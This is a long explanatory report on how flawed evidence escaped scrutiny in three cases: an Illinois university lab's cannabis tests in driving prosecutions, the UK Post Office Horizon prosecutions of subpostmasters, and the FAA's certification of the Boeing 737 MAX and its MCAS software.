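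The urine test could show only that a driver had used cannabis at some point in the past few weeks, not that he had THC in his blood while driving. THC itself does not appear in urine, because the body first turns it into by-products (metabolites), which can remain there for up to 24 days. Bash's method converted the metabolites back into THC and measured that. The State Police laboratories decided that only blood was suitable for testing. Bash told Injustice Watch that the law was vague, so her laboratory had reported the numbers and left lawyers and judges to interpret them. But at the trial of Dwan Thompson, whom police had stopped for speeding in 2017, she testified that the metabolites were ultimately the same as the drug.

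Thompson's public defender, Kevin McMahon, called a toxicologist with decades of experience in the State Police laboratory to contradict her. The judge, who said he "stunk at science", found that the roadside sobriety tests did not prove impairment but convicted Thompson on the laboratory result. An appeals court held that it could not second-guess his choice between the experts.

Blood was the right fluid to test, but the laboratory's instrument could not separate two chemically similar forms of THC, delta-8 and delta-9, and reported both as delta-9. The Illinois limit applies only to delta-9, and delta-8 is legal in the state. A driver with 3 nanograms of delta-9 and 4 of delta-8 could therefore appear to have 7 nanograms of delta-9, well over the limit.

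### Who knew, and when

Laboratory records show that a junior analyst ran a test on 31 March 2021 and found that the instrument did not distinguish the two forms. The State Police laboratories had the same problem and wrote to prosecutors across the state in May. They eventually issued corrected reports in 1,110 cases. The day after the State Police letter, an official at the Cook County prosecutor's office asked Bash whether her method could separate the two forms in blood, and she said it could. Two years later, she reminded Larsen in an email that "we couldn't see the difference when it was mixed with delta-9", and he replied that he remembered. Larsen did not notify prosecutors until May 2024, after the laboratory had stopped testing people.

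Bash says that the laboratory could tell the two forms apart and would have noticed any delta-8, and that she has always acted ethically. Lawyers hired by the university reported in 2025 that the laboratory's leaders had "missed the significance" of the 2021 result. The lawyers called the laboratory's methods appropriate "at all times", but according to ABC7 Chicago's *New fallout for UIC lab accused of providing flawed results*, they also said it should have modified those methods to separate the two forms. These two conclusions seem to contradict each other. The toxicologist the lawyers had consulted told Injustice Watch that he knew nothing about the urine protocols.

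Throughout this period the laboratory was accredited by ANAB, a national body that audits laboratories. ANAB mainly checks that a laboratory has written procedures and follows them. It does not review how analysts testify or whether the science behind a test is valid, so it could have audited the urine test for years without examining what the results meant. It investigated Bash's testimony only after an anonymous complaint in 2023. She had told a court that a driver with THC well below the legal limit was "scientifically" under the influence. ANAB upheld the complaint that her testimony was inaccurate and unqualified, but rejected the claim that she had been untruthful. At an inspection in February 2024, its auditors also found that months of calibration records were missing and that the laboratory had no rule against analysts reviewing their own work.

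The laboratory issued more than 2,200 reports on cannabis in blood or urine, mostly in drink- and drug-driving investigations across 17 counties. It never worked out how many of the reports were wrong, though not all were. Thompson and 17 other defendants won exoneration in January 2025, and by 2026 Injustice Watch counted nearly two dozen known wrongful convictions. Defence lawyers believe hundreds more people have convictions based on the laboratory's work. In May 2026, Lake County prosecutors dropped charges against Derek Drake over a fatal crash because of what they called "scientifically erroneous evidence"; he had spent more than a year in jail (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026, *Marijuana DUI case dropped over 'erroneous evidence' from UIC drug testing lab*).

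### Independent of the police, but not of its customers

The National Academies' committee had wanted forensic laboratories outside the control of law enforcement, and the university's laboratory met that condition because it belonged to a college of pharmacy. Yet it was the State Police laboratories that refused to test urine and corrected their blood results within months. Separation from law enforcement may remove one source of pressure on examiners, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks their method. University officials watched the laboratory's finances, but Injustice Watch found no sign that they knew much about its science.

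The police were still the customers, and they could choose the test that suited them. The university's laboratory was the only one that offered to measure THC in urine for Illinois prosecutors. A deputy chief in Carol Stream, one of its busiest clients, said that urine was less invasive to collect than blood and did not require a trained phlebotomist. Billing for cannabis tests rose from $4,455 in 2016 to $37,650 in 2017. Profit was probably not the laboratory's main motive, because human testing brought in less than 5 percent of its revenue from 2017 to 2024 and, according to the university, the work ended because it lost money.

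Bash returned to court even after the laboratory's failures became public. Dukmasova (2026), in *Discredited UIC lab manager Jennifer Bash is back on the witness stand*, reported that prosecutors in Winnebago County called her to testify in two cannabis driving cases in 2026, although they had heard about serious problems at the laboratory in 2024. The most likely reason is that a prosecutor with an old result usually needs the analyst who produced it to explain it in court, and dropping the result may mean dropping the charge.

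That option remained open. In 2025 Bash still held her professional certification, and prosecutors could cite the university's report that its analysts had not knowingly given false testimony. In March 2026 the Illinois Forensic Science Commission called that report insufficient and said it suggested a fundamental lack of understanding of forensic toxicology, according to *Report on UIC lab falls short in addressing allegedly flawed results* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026). But the commission is only advisory and cannot discipline an analyst or stop her from testifying.

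### Why a guilty plea ends the checking

Most defendants' cases end before a judge would examine a method. In a plea bargain, the defendant pleads guilty, usually in return for a lesser charge or a lighter sentence, and gives up the right to a trial. According to Sharman, well over 95 percent of state and federal convictions come from pleas. Many of those defendants are no doubt guilty and would lose at trial on other evidence. But if a method contributes to 100 convictions and pleas are as common among them as elsewhere, fewer than five will follow a trial, and only some of the defendants tried will have a lawyer who hires an expert.

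A weak method can produce a plea by making a conviction seem more likely. In 2018 a young mother in Washington state called 911 because her baby had stopped breathing. A detective who had just taken Harpster's class noticed that she had said "hi" to the dispatcher, which counts as too polite under his method, and a supervisor reclassified the death as suspicious. Three pathologists could not conclude from the physical evidence that the death was a homicide, though one changed his mind after police told him some of the mother's statements. Prosecutors charged her with murder, which carried a possible life sentence. She took a plea deal for manslaughter without admitting guilt and served about two years.

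Suppose a defendant in her position expects 20 years in prison if a jury convicts her. If her lawyer puts the chance of conviction at 5 percent, a trial would mean one year in prison on average, so she should refuse a two-year deal. If the police analysis of her call raises the chance to 20 percent, the average rises to four years, and the deal looks better even if she is innocent. She could then plead guilty without any expert having examined the analysis.

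Supporters say the method only provides leads. Jason Kiddey, an Ohio detective, calls it "a building block". He had only a 911 recording when he began questioning a widower, who confessed after almost six hours to giving his wife the methadone that killed her, and later took a plea deal. Kiddey may have been right about him, but one success doesn't show how many innocent callers would display the same signs, and nobody tested the method in that case either.

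The cannabis cases carried smaller penalties, but defendants had just as strong an incentive to plead guilty, because most charges were misdemeanours and a toxicologist could easily cost more than the fine. To get around this cost, McMahon pooled ten clients' cases into one hearing in April 2023 and flew in Marilyn Huestis, a leading expert on THC and driving, to argue that the judge should bar Bash's testimony. County prosecutors dropped their one case before Huestis testified. She said that in more than fifty years she had never heard another toxicologist treat THC and its by-products in urine as equivalent.

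The village of Carol Stream dropped the other nine cases before Bash could respond, so the judge never ruled on the method. The laboratory had stopped measuring THC in urine after the hearing. In July, after the cases were dropped, Bash wrote to the Carol Stream police that the laboratory could resume the tests "if people are comfortable with it".

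## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Many of the people the British Post Office prosecuted for theft and false accounting pleaded guilty before anyone had properly tested the evidence against them. That evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied and the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the Post Office prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014. Other prosecutors used Horizon's figures too, so the total across the UK was higher. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts it at about 1,000 people prosecuted and convicted.

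### How a shortfall became a crime

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices under contract. At the end of each trading period, usually about a month, a subpostmaster counted her cash and stock and compared them with the amounts shown in Horizon. If she was short, the Post Office expected her to pay the difference or accept it as a debt. Horizon gave her no way to dispute the figure on screen, and she had to sign off the accounts before she could start the next period. Some subpostmasters paid out of their savings. Others declared cash they did not have and hoped the error would correct itself. Such a declaration could count as false accounting even if the shortfall had never been real.

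The Post Office considered itself the victim of these losses. Its own investigators interviewed the subpostmaster, and its lawyers decided whether to charge her. It also decided whether to ask Fujitsu for the detailed transaction records that might have cleared her. In an ordinary theft case in England, the police investigate and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides on charges, so at least two organisations with no financial stake look at the evidence. The Post Office did not hand most of its prosecutions to the CPS until 2014.

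Jo Hamilton ran a village branch in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its investigator had reported that he could find no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge after she agreed to repay the money and plead guilty to false accounting. According to the Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Post Office would not accept her plea if she blamed the computer.

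### One delivery, recorded four times

The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes many of Horizon's faults. One is named after Dalmellington, a Scottish village where a subpostmistress encountered it in October 2015. She was moving £8,000 in cash from her main branch to an outreach branch, a part-time service run from the main one.

The cash travelled in a pouch with a barcode. When it arrived, she scanned the barcode and pressed a key to accept the delivery, after which the screen should have closed. An automatic log-out at the wrong moment could stop it from closing. When the screen stayed open, she pressed the key again, and each time Horizon recorded another delivery of the same pouch.

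| Key presses | Cash delivered | Cash Horizon recorded | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £8,000 | £16,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £8,000 | £24,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £8,000 | £32,000 | £24,000 |

At the end of the period, the branch would have appeared £24,000 short, as if somebody had stolen the money. Fujitsu later found 112 duplicated deliveries going back to 2010. Staff had corrected most of them, which they could do if they noticed that one pouch had left the main branch but four had apparently arrived. If nobody noticed, the subpostmaster would owe the money.

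By 2015 the Post Office had largely stopped bringing its own prosecutions, and nobody prosecuted this subpostmistress. A defendant in her position would have had printouts showing four deliveries. To prove her innocence, she would have needed to show that three of them never happened, using the other branch's records, her counter's log and, ideally, Fujitsu's record of the same fault elsewhere.

### The presumption that the computer was right

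Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the record. According to Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail because of these technical requirements. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999.

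Since then the courts have applied a common law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, if the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. Showing that the software may have been faulty is hard for the defence if the other side holds the evidence of faults.

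Fujitsu's support staff described faults and how to deal with them in a "known error log", which subpostmasters usually did not know existed. The Post Office could dismiss a subpostmaster's request for everything about Horizon's reliability as a fishing expedition, but she could not name a specific fault without the log. American defendants who want the source code of DNA software face much the same problem. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to locate a fault themselves.

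Section 69 might not have prevented the scandal, because it was a weak rule. The House of Lords had decided in 1993 that a store detective familiar with the shop's tills could vouch for them, and that no computer expert was necessary. Fujitsu could probably have found somebody to vouch for Horizon just as easily. The Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious or the result of somebody entering the wrong data. The Dalmellington fault was neither, and the false figure it produced looked exactly like a theft.

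### What Fujitsu's expert told the courts

When subpostmasters did blame Horizon, the Post Office often turned to Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer who knew the system as well as anyone. In October 2010 he was the main technical witness against Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey accused of stealing about £74,000. Misra had her own expert, Charles McLachlan, but he had to rely on the data the Post Office supplied.

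Jenkins told the jury about one fault, discovered at a branch in Falkirk, and said that Fujitsu had fixed it and that he saw no sign of it in Misra's records. He did not mention another fault that he had described in an internal note weeks earlier. That fault could make a shortfall or surplus disappear from the branch's screen while it remained in the Post Office's central accounts. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office had met to discuss what would happen if subpostmasters found out, and wrote in the meeting notes that this "could provide branches ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

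The second fault affected Horizon Online, a newer version that Misra's branch had never used, so it could not have caused her shortfall. It was still relevant to the jury's decision, because an expert who vouches for a supplier's software should disclose that the supplier has just found a serious accounting fault in its successor, particularly if some of the people involved would rather keep it quiet. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer hoped that the verdict would discourage other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

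In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had breached his duties as an expert by failing to tell the courts about faults he knew of. Clarke advised the Post Office not to use him again. The Post Office did not share this advice with the people it had already convicted, and lawyers for Hamilton and the other appellants first saw it in late 2020. Jenkins told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. If so, the Post Office's lawyers share the blame for juries not hearing about the faults.

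### Lee Castleton alone, and 555 claimants together

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had an apparent shortfall of about £26,000. When the Post Office sued him for it, he couldn't afford a lawyer for the trial and represented himself. In 2007 the judge found that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects and ordered Castleton to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. Other subpostmasters could then see how much money they might lose if they challenged Horizon in court.

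Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales in a similar dispute, brought the subpostmasters together in a campaign group in 2009. Under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. Second Sight's interim report in 2013 disclosed two faults that had affected a total of 76 branches, which led Clarke to examine Jenkins's evidence. But Second Sight depended on the Post Office for documents as well as for its fee. When it pressed for the prosecution files, the Post Office refused to hand over many of them, and in 2015 ended its contract.

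Bates and 554 others then sued the Post Office in the High Court, with money from a litigation funder, a company that pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. The main benefit of suing as a group was sharing the cost of proving that Horizon had faults. That cost is about the same for one claimant as for 555, because somebody has to obtain and read the same error logs. It would make no sense for one claimant to spend millions of pounds contesting a debt of £26,000, but with hundreds of claimants the sum in dispute was large enough to attract a funder.

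The funding also allowed the claimants to keep going while the Post Office fought hard. Halfway through the Horizon trial, the Post Office asked the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, to step down for apparent bias, but he refused. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

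### What the error logs revealed

The Post Office's lawyers first disputed that the known error log was relevant, and suggested it was not the Post Office's to disclose. Once the claimants obtained it, their expert, Jason Coyne, could search thousands of entries and the tickets support staff had written about individual faults. He could also compare Fujitsu's internal account of a fault with what the Post Office had told the branch.

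The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, signed joint statements with the opposing expert. They listed 29 possible faults and agreed that there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 of them had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. This agreement was the most useful thing the competing experts produced, because the Post Office could not easily dismiss even the lower figure when it came from its own expert.

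The experts still disagreed about what the faults meant. Worden argued from averages that they were far too rare to explain more than a small part of the claimants' losses, and Fraser rejected that analysis. An invented example shows how such averages can mislead. Suppose that 12,000 branches close their accounts 12 times a year, and that a fault creates a large false shortfall once in every 20,000 closings. Horizon would be right 99.995 percent of the time but still produce about seven false shortfalls a year, or about 100 over 14 years. If each led to a prosecution, they would account for roughly one in seven of the Post Office's 736 prosecutions. The investigators mainly looked at branches with shortfalls, where the system's rare failures would be concentrated.

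The claimants also called Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team. He testified that Fujitsu's engineers could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had publicly denied for years. Fujitsu's witnesses at first disputed parts of his evidence but later accepted its substance. After that, the Post Office could no longer argue that only people in the branch could have changed the branch's figures.

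In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the first version of Horizon Online, introduced in 2010, also had significant faults. He considered the version in use by 2019 far better. He compared the Post Office's refusal to accept the evidence to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He was also concerned enough about what Fujitsu employees had told other courts that he referred the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

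The Post Office settled the case for about £58 million on 11 December 2019, five days before Fraser published his judgment. If the two sides had settled before the trial, there would have been no ruling on the faults, and the convicted subpostmasters would have had much less to take to the Court of Appeal. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* notes that most of the settlement went on legal fees. Some also went to the litigation funder, which left the claimants with roughly £12 million, a little over £20,000 each. The government later set up a separate scheme to compensate them.

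### Quashing the convictions

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the cases of 42 former subpostmasters to the Court of Appeal. In April 2021 the judges quashed 39 of the convictions. They held that the Post Office had made a fair trial impossible by failing to investigate and disclose evidence properly, and that prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience.

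Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* explains that the judges relied on Fraser's findings. They quashed the convictions of people who had pleaded guilty as well as those a jury had convicted. They upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. Some subpostmasters presumably did steal, and a faulty accounting system also makes real thefts harder to prove.

Individual appeals were slow, and many people were too frightened or exhausted to start one. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed whole categories of convictions without court review. Critics objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and that some guilty people would go free. Ministers accepted the second risk to clear the innocent quickly. By early 2026 the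 Ministry of Justice had identified 611 convictions quashed under the Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered letters asking for details of their convictions.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covered the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and left the question of blame for later. He found that Fujitsu employees and some senior people at the Post Office had known that the original Horizon could make errors. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of Horizon. By the end of September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to over 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's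 *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The police do not expect to send files to prosecutors before early 2028. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and needed almost twice as many staff to send files by then. By 1 December 2026 they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to a BBC headline in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

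Horizon may not have been the first system to produce false shortfalls. Before it, some branches used a program called Capture, which the Post Office distributed. Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, that of a woman who had since died. In October the government announced an independent investigation of the software branches used before Horizon.

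### Should the presumption go?

Ministers have known since at least 2019 that the presumption can protect faulty software, but successive governments have still defended it, mainly for practical reasons. Almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, such as phone records, card payments or a breath test. If prosecutors had to prove that every device was working, trials would take longer and cost more, usually to check machines that nobody seriously doubts. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes two former ministers, from different parties, making this argument in very similar words.

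According to BCS, the professional body for IT, the Ministry of Justice has also argued that the presumption did not cause the scandal. The ministry blames the Post Office's deliberate failure to examine and disclose evidence, which it says a change in the presumption could not have prevented. Misra's trial partly supports this view, because the jury heard an expert vouch for Horizon and the Post Office did not need to rely on the presumption alone. But the presumption also affects disclosure. A prosecutor who may assume that the computer was right has less reason to look for its error log, and a defendant who can't identify a fault is less likely to persuade a judge to order the log's disclosure.

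In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on reform. It wanted any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but to exclude evidence that a device merely records. Prosecutors would then not have to prove the reliability of every text message. But Horizon evidence could fit either category. The Post Office could have described the Dalmellington entries as a simple record of four deliveries, although the software had generated three of the entries for deliveries that never happened.

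Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed two replacements for the presumption during debates on the Victims and Courts Bill. The first, in February 2026, would have restored section 69, requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software were reliable. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported it. The second, in March, was more limited. It would have removed the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

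The second version answers most of the objection about cost, because the parties would argue only about evidence that somebody disputes. It would give less protection to a defendant like Hamilton, who pleaded guilty and never challenged the system in court. It also depends on the defence having grounds for a challenge. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who supported the amendment, asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

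Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since his time as an MP, thought the practical objections were exaggerated. He cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He said criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt". The comparison is encouraging, but their courts work differently, and a short summary can't show how strictly judges apply the rules.

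The minister preferred to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts manage cases. Chakrabarti accepted this and withdrew her amendment, and the bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026. Arbuthnot complained that this approach left the presumption in place. New rules could still help a great deal if they required prosecutors to obtain and disclose the supplier's error log whenever a case depends mainly on an organisation's own software. This would not affect most prosecutions, and a subpostmaster would no longer have to identify a fault before she could see the log.

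## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment made by the manufacturer

Safety approval has no equivalent of the defence lawyer who attacks the prosecution's evidence in a criminal trial. A manufacturer assembles the evidence that its aircraft is safe, a regulator reviews it, and nobody in the process gains by proving it wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Regulators then grounded the type for 20 months, as NBC Bay Area reported. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had rated that hazard as moderate, mainly because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds.

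### Why Boeing employees work for the regulator

The FAA must find that an aircraft's design meets its rules before airlines may fly the aircraft. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer make many of those findings on its behalf while they stay on the company's payroll.

After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation board, led it. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes delegation as common around the world, because it gives regulators expertise they would otherwise lack. Delegation also spreads the work. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom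 24 were engineers.

Defenders of delegation can also point to commercial aviation's safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. This record is better evidence than a forensic method's record in court, because a crash is much harder to overlook than a wrongful conviction. But a safety record can't show whether anyone has checked a particular assumption in a new design.

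The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS. Hart's panel thought that extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved. But the FAA had assigned only two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers with little relevant experience.

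### How Boeing rated the hazard

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is already high. If the angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later.

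*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing rated the risk of MCAS activating when it should not. The NTSB investigates accidents. It told the Senate that it does not set operating standards or certify aircraft, so it had no part in approving the MAX.

Manufacturers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the category, the rarer the failure must be and the more protection the design needs. A "major" failure may reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Boeing classified an unwanted, full-strength MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

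For less usual flight conditions the rating was "hazardous", which meant a probability of at most one in ten million. Boeing counted the low chance of being in those conditions, which it took as one in 1,000. MCAS itself could then fail as often as one time in 10,000 and still pass:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Hart's panel objected that the FAA guidance gave the one-in-1,000 figure for choosing test flights, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

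The "major" rating for normal flight depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and follow their memorised procedures. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions on all its models and based them on FAA guidance.

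### Four seconds to respond

FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. The assessment of MCAS applied the same four seconds to airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, two Lion Air crews who faced the fault took about eight seconds to respond. In that time, the stabiliser would have moved about 2.2 degrees.

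Hart's panel found no studies to support the FAA's timings. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots also know they are being tested and which fault is coming, so they will probably respond faster than they would on a routine flight. Firearms examiners who know they are being tested may instead become more cautious.

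### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested part of its assumption by having pilots fly an engineering simulator in which the stabiliser moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column growing heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the failures that might trigger MCAS.

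But the cause of a malfunction affects what else the pilots see and hear. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, which was the opposite of what these crews needed to do.

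| Assumption | How Boeing checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots will recognise and counter an unwanted movement | Simulator tests without the other alerts | Neither accident crew immediately began the right procedure |
| Pilots will respond correctly despite a stall warning and conflicting readings | No test | Both accident crews faced these together |
| Pilots will trim fully after each movement, so repeats add no danger | Reliance on FAA guidance | The Lion Air crew did not fully counter the last few |
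| MAX pilots will have experience of the previous 737 | Not validated | The Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to the MAX |

The flight before the first crash gives Boeing's assumptions some support. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how another Lion Air crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain recognised a runaway stabiliser, switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. But a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, had warned him that the aircraft was diving, and most crews would not have had that help. The captain also switched the trim back on a few minutes later, and the problem returned almost at once.

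After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency instruction for pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but by then the plane was badly out of trim. They had to use the manual trim wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases. The flight data suggest that they switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel, so it could not have prepared anyone for this difficulty.

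### One sensor and a more powerful MCAS

Boeing first designed the MAX's version of MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. Its engineers did not see it as new, partly because a military tanker already used a similar system. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. Hart wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

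Boeing had pilots try the revised version in a motion simulator and kept the hazard rating. But it did not update the written safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software, including the version the FAA certified.

The rules for updating an existing aircraft also made it easy to overlook the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had to reassess the parts it changed and any parts those changes affected. It had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them. The danger was that the sensors could affect MCAS, which the rule did not cover.

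Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered only the worst case for the sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore missed what MCAS could do after a single false reading, which is much more likely than both sensors failing.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the pilots would trim the aircraft back each time. But if each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim after five activations, the same as after one activation with no response. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's trim authority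 as safety issues.

The airline and its suppliers made mistakes too. The Independent reported that the faulty sensor was second-hand and had not been properly tested before mechanics fitted it. According to DW, investigators said Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after earlier faults. But sensors do fail, and a safety assessment is meant to make sure that one failure doesn't bring down an aircraft.

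### An untested assumption and missing information

Critics accused Boeing of relying on a bad assumption and of failing to tell the regulator how MCAS worked. Disclosing how MCAS worked would not have corrected the assumption.

The evidence that the FAA lacked information is strong. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported the panel's view that Boeing had failed to brief regulators adequately. Some FAA staff knew of MCAS, but Boeing's documents described it in scattered places and did not make clear which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, so the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about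 MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

Boeing's structure also made it harder for doubts to reach the FAA. Employees acting for the agency had to try to resolve problems internally before raising them with FAA specialists, and the agency had learned from interviews that these employees faced undue pressure.

The assumption about pilots was different because the FAA already knew about it and endorsed it in its own guidance. Indonesian investigators said Boeing's assumptions matched industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The Transportation Department Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, although the FAA did not fully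 understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and the FAA had failed to catch the problem. Hart's panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer aircraft, and that a special review might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. That seems plausible for a mechanical problem, but FAA staff might not have questioned the assumed pilot response time, since the agency had very few specialists in human performance and the figure came from its own guidance.

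### What changed after 2020

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop tools for testing assumptions about pilots, and standards for systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first.

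The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf. The FAA may not delegate key safety findings on critical features of an airliner's design until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. Two months later, the House Transportation Committee (2021) called the certification process "deeply flawed" and urged the FAA to carry out the law without delay. The inspector general still doubted that the FAA's oversight could catch the next serious problem at Boeing, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still short of engineering resources.

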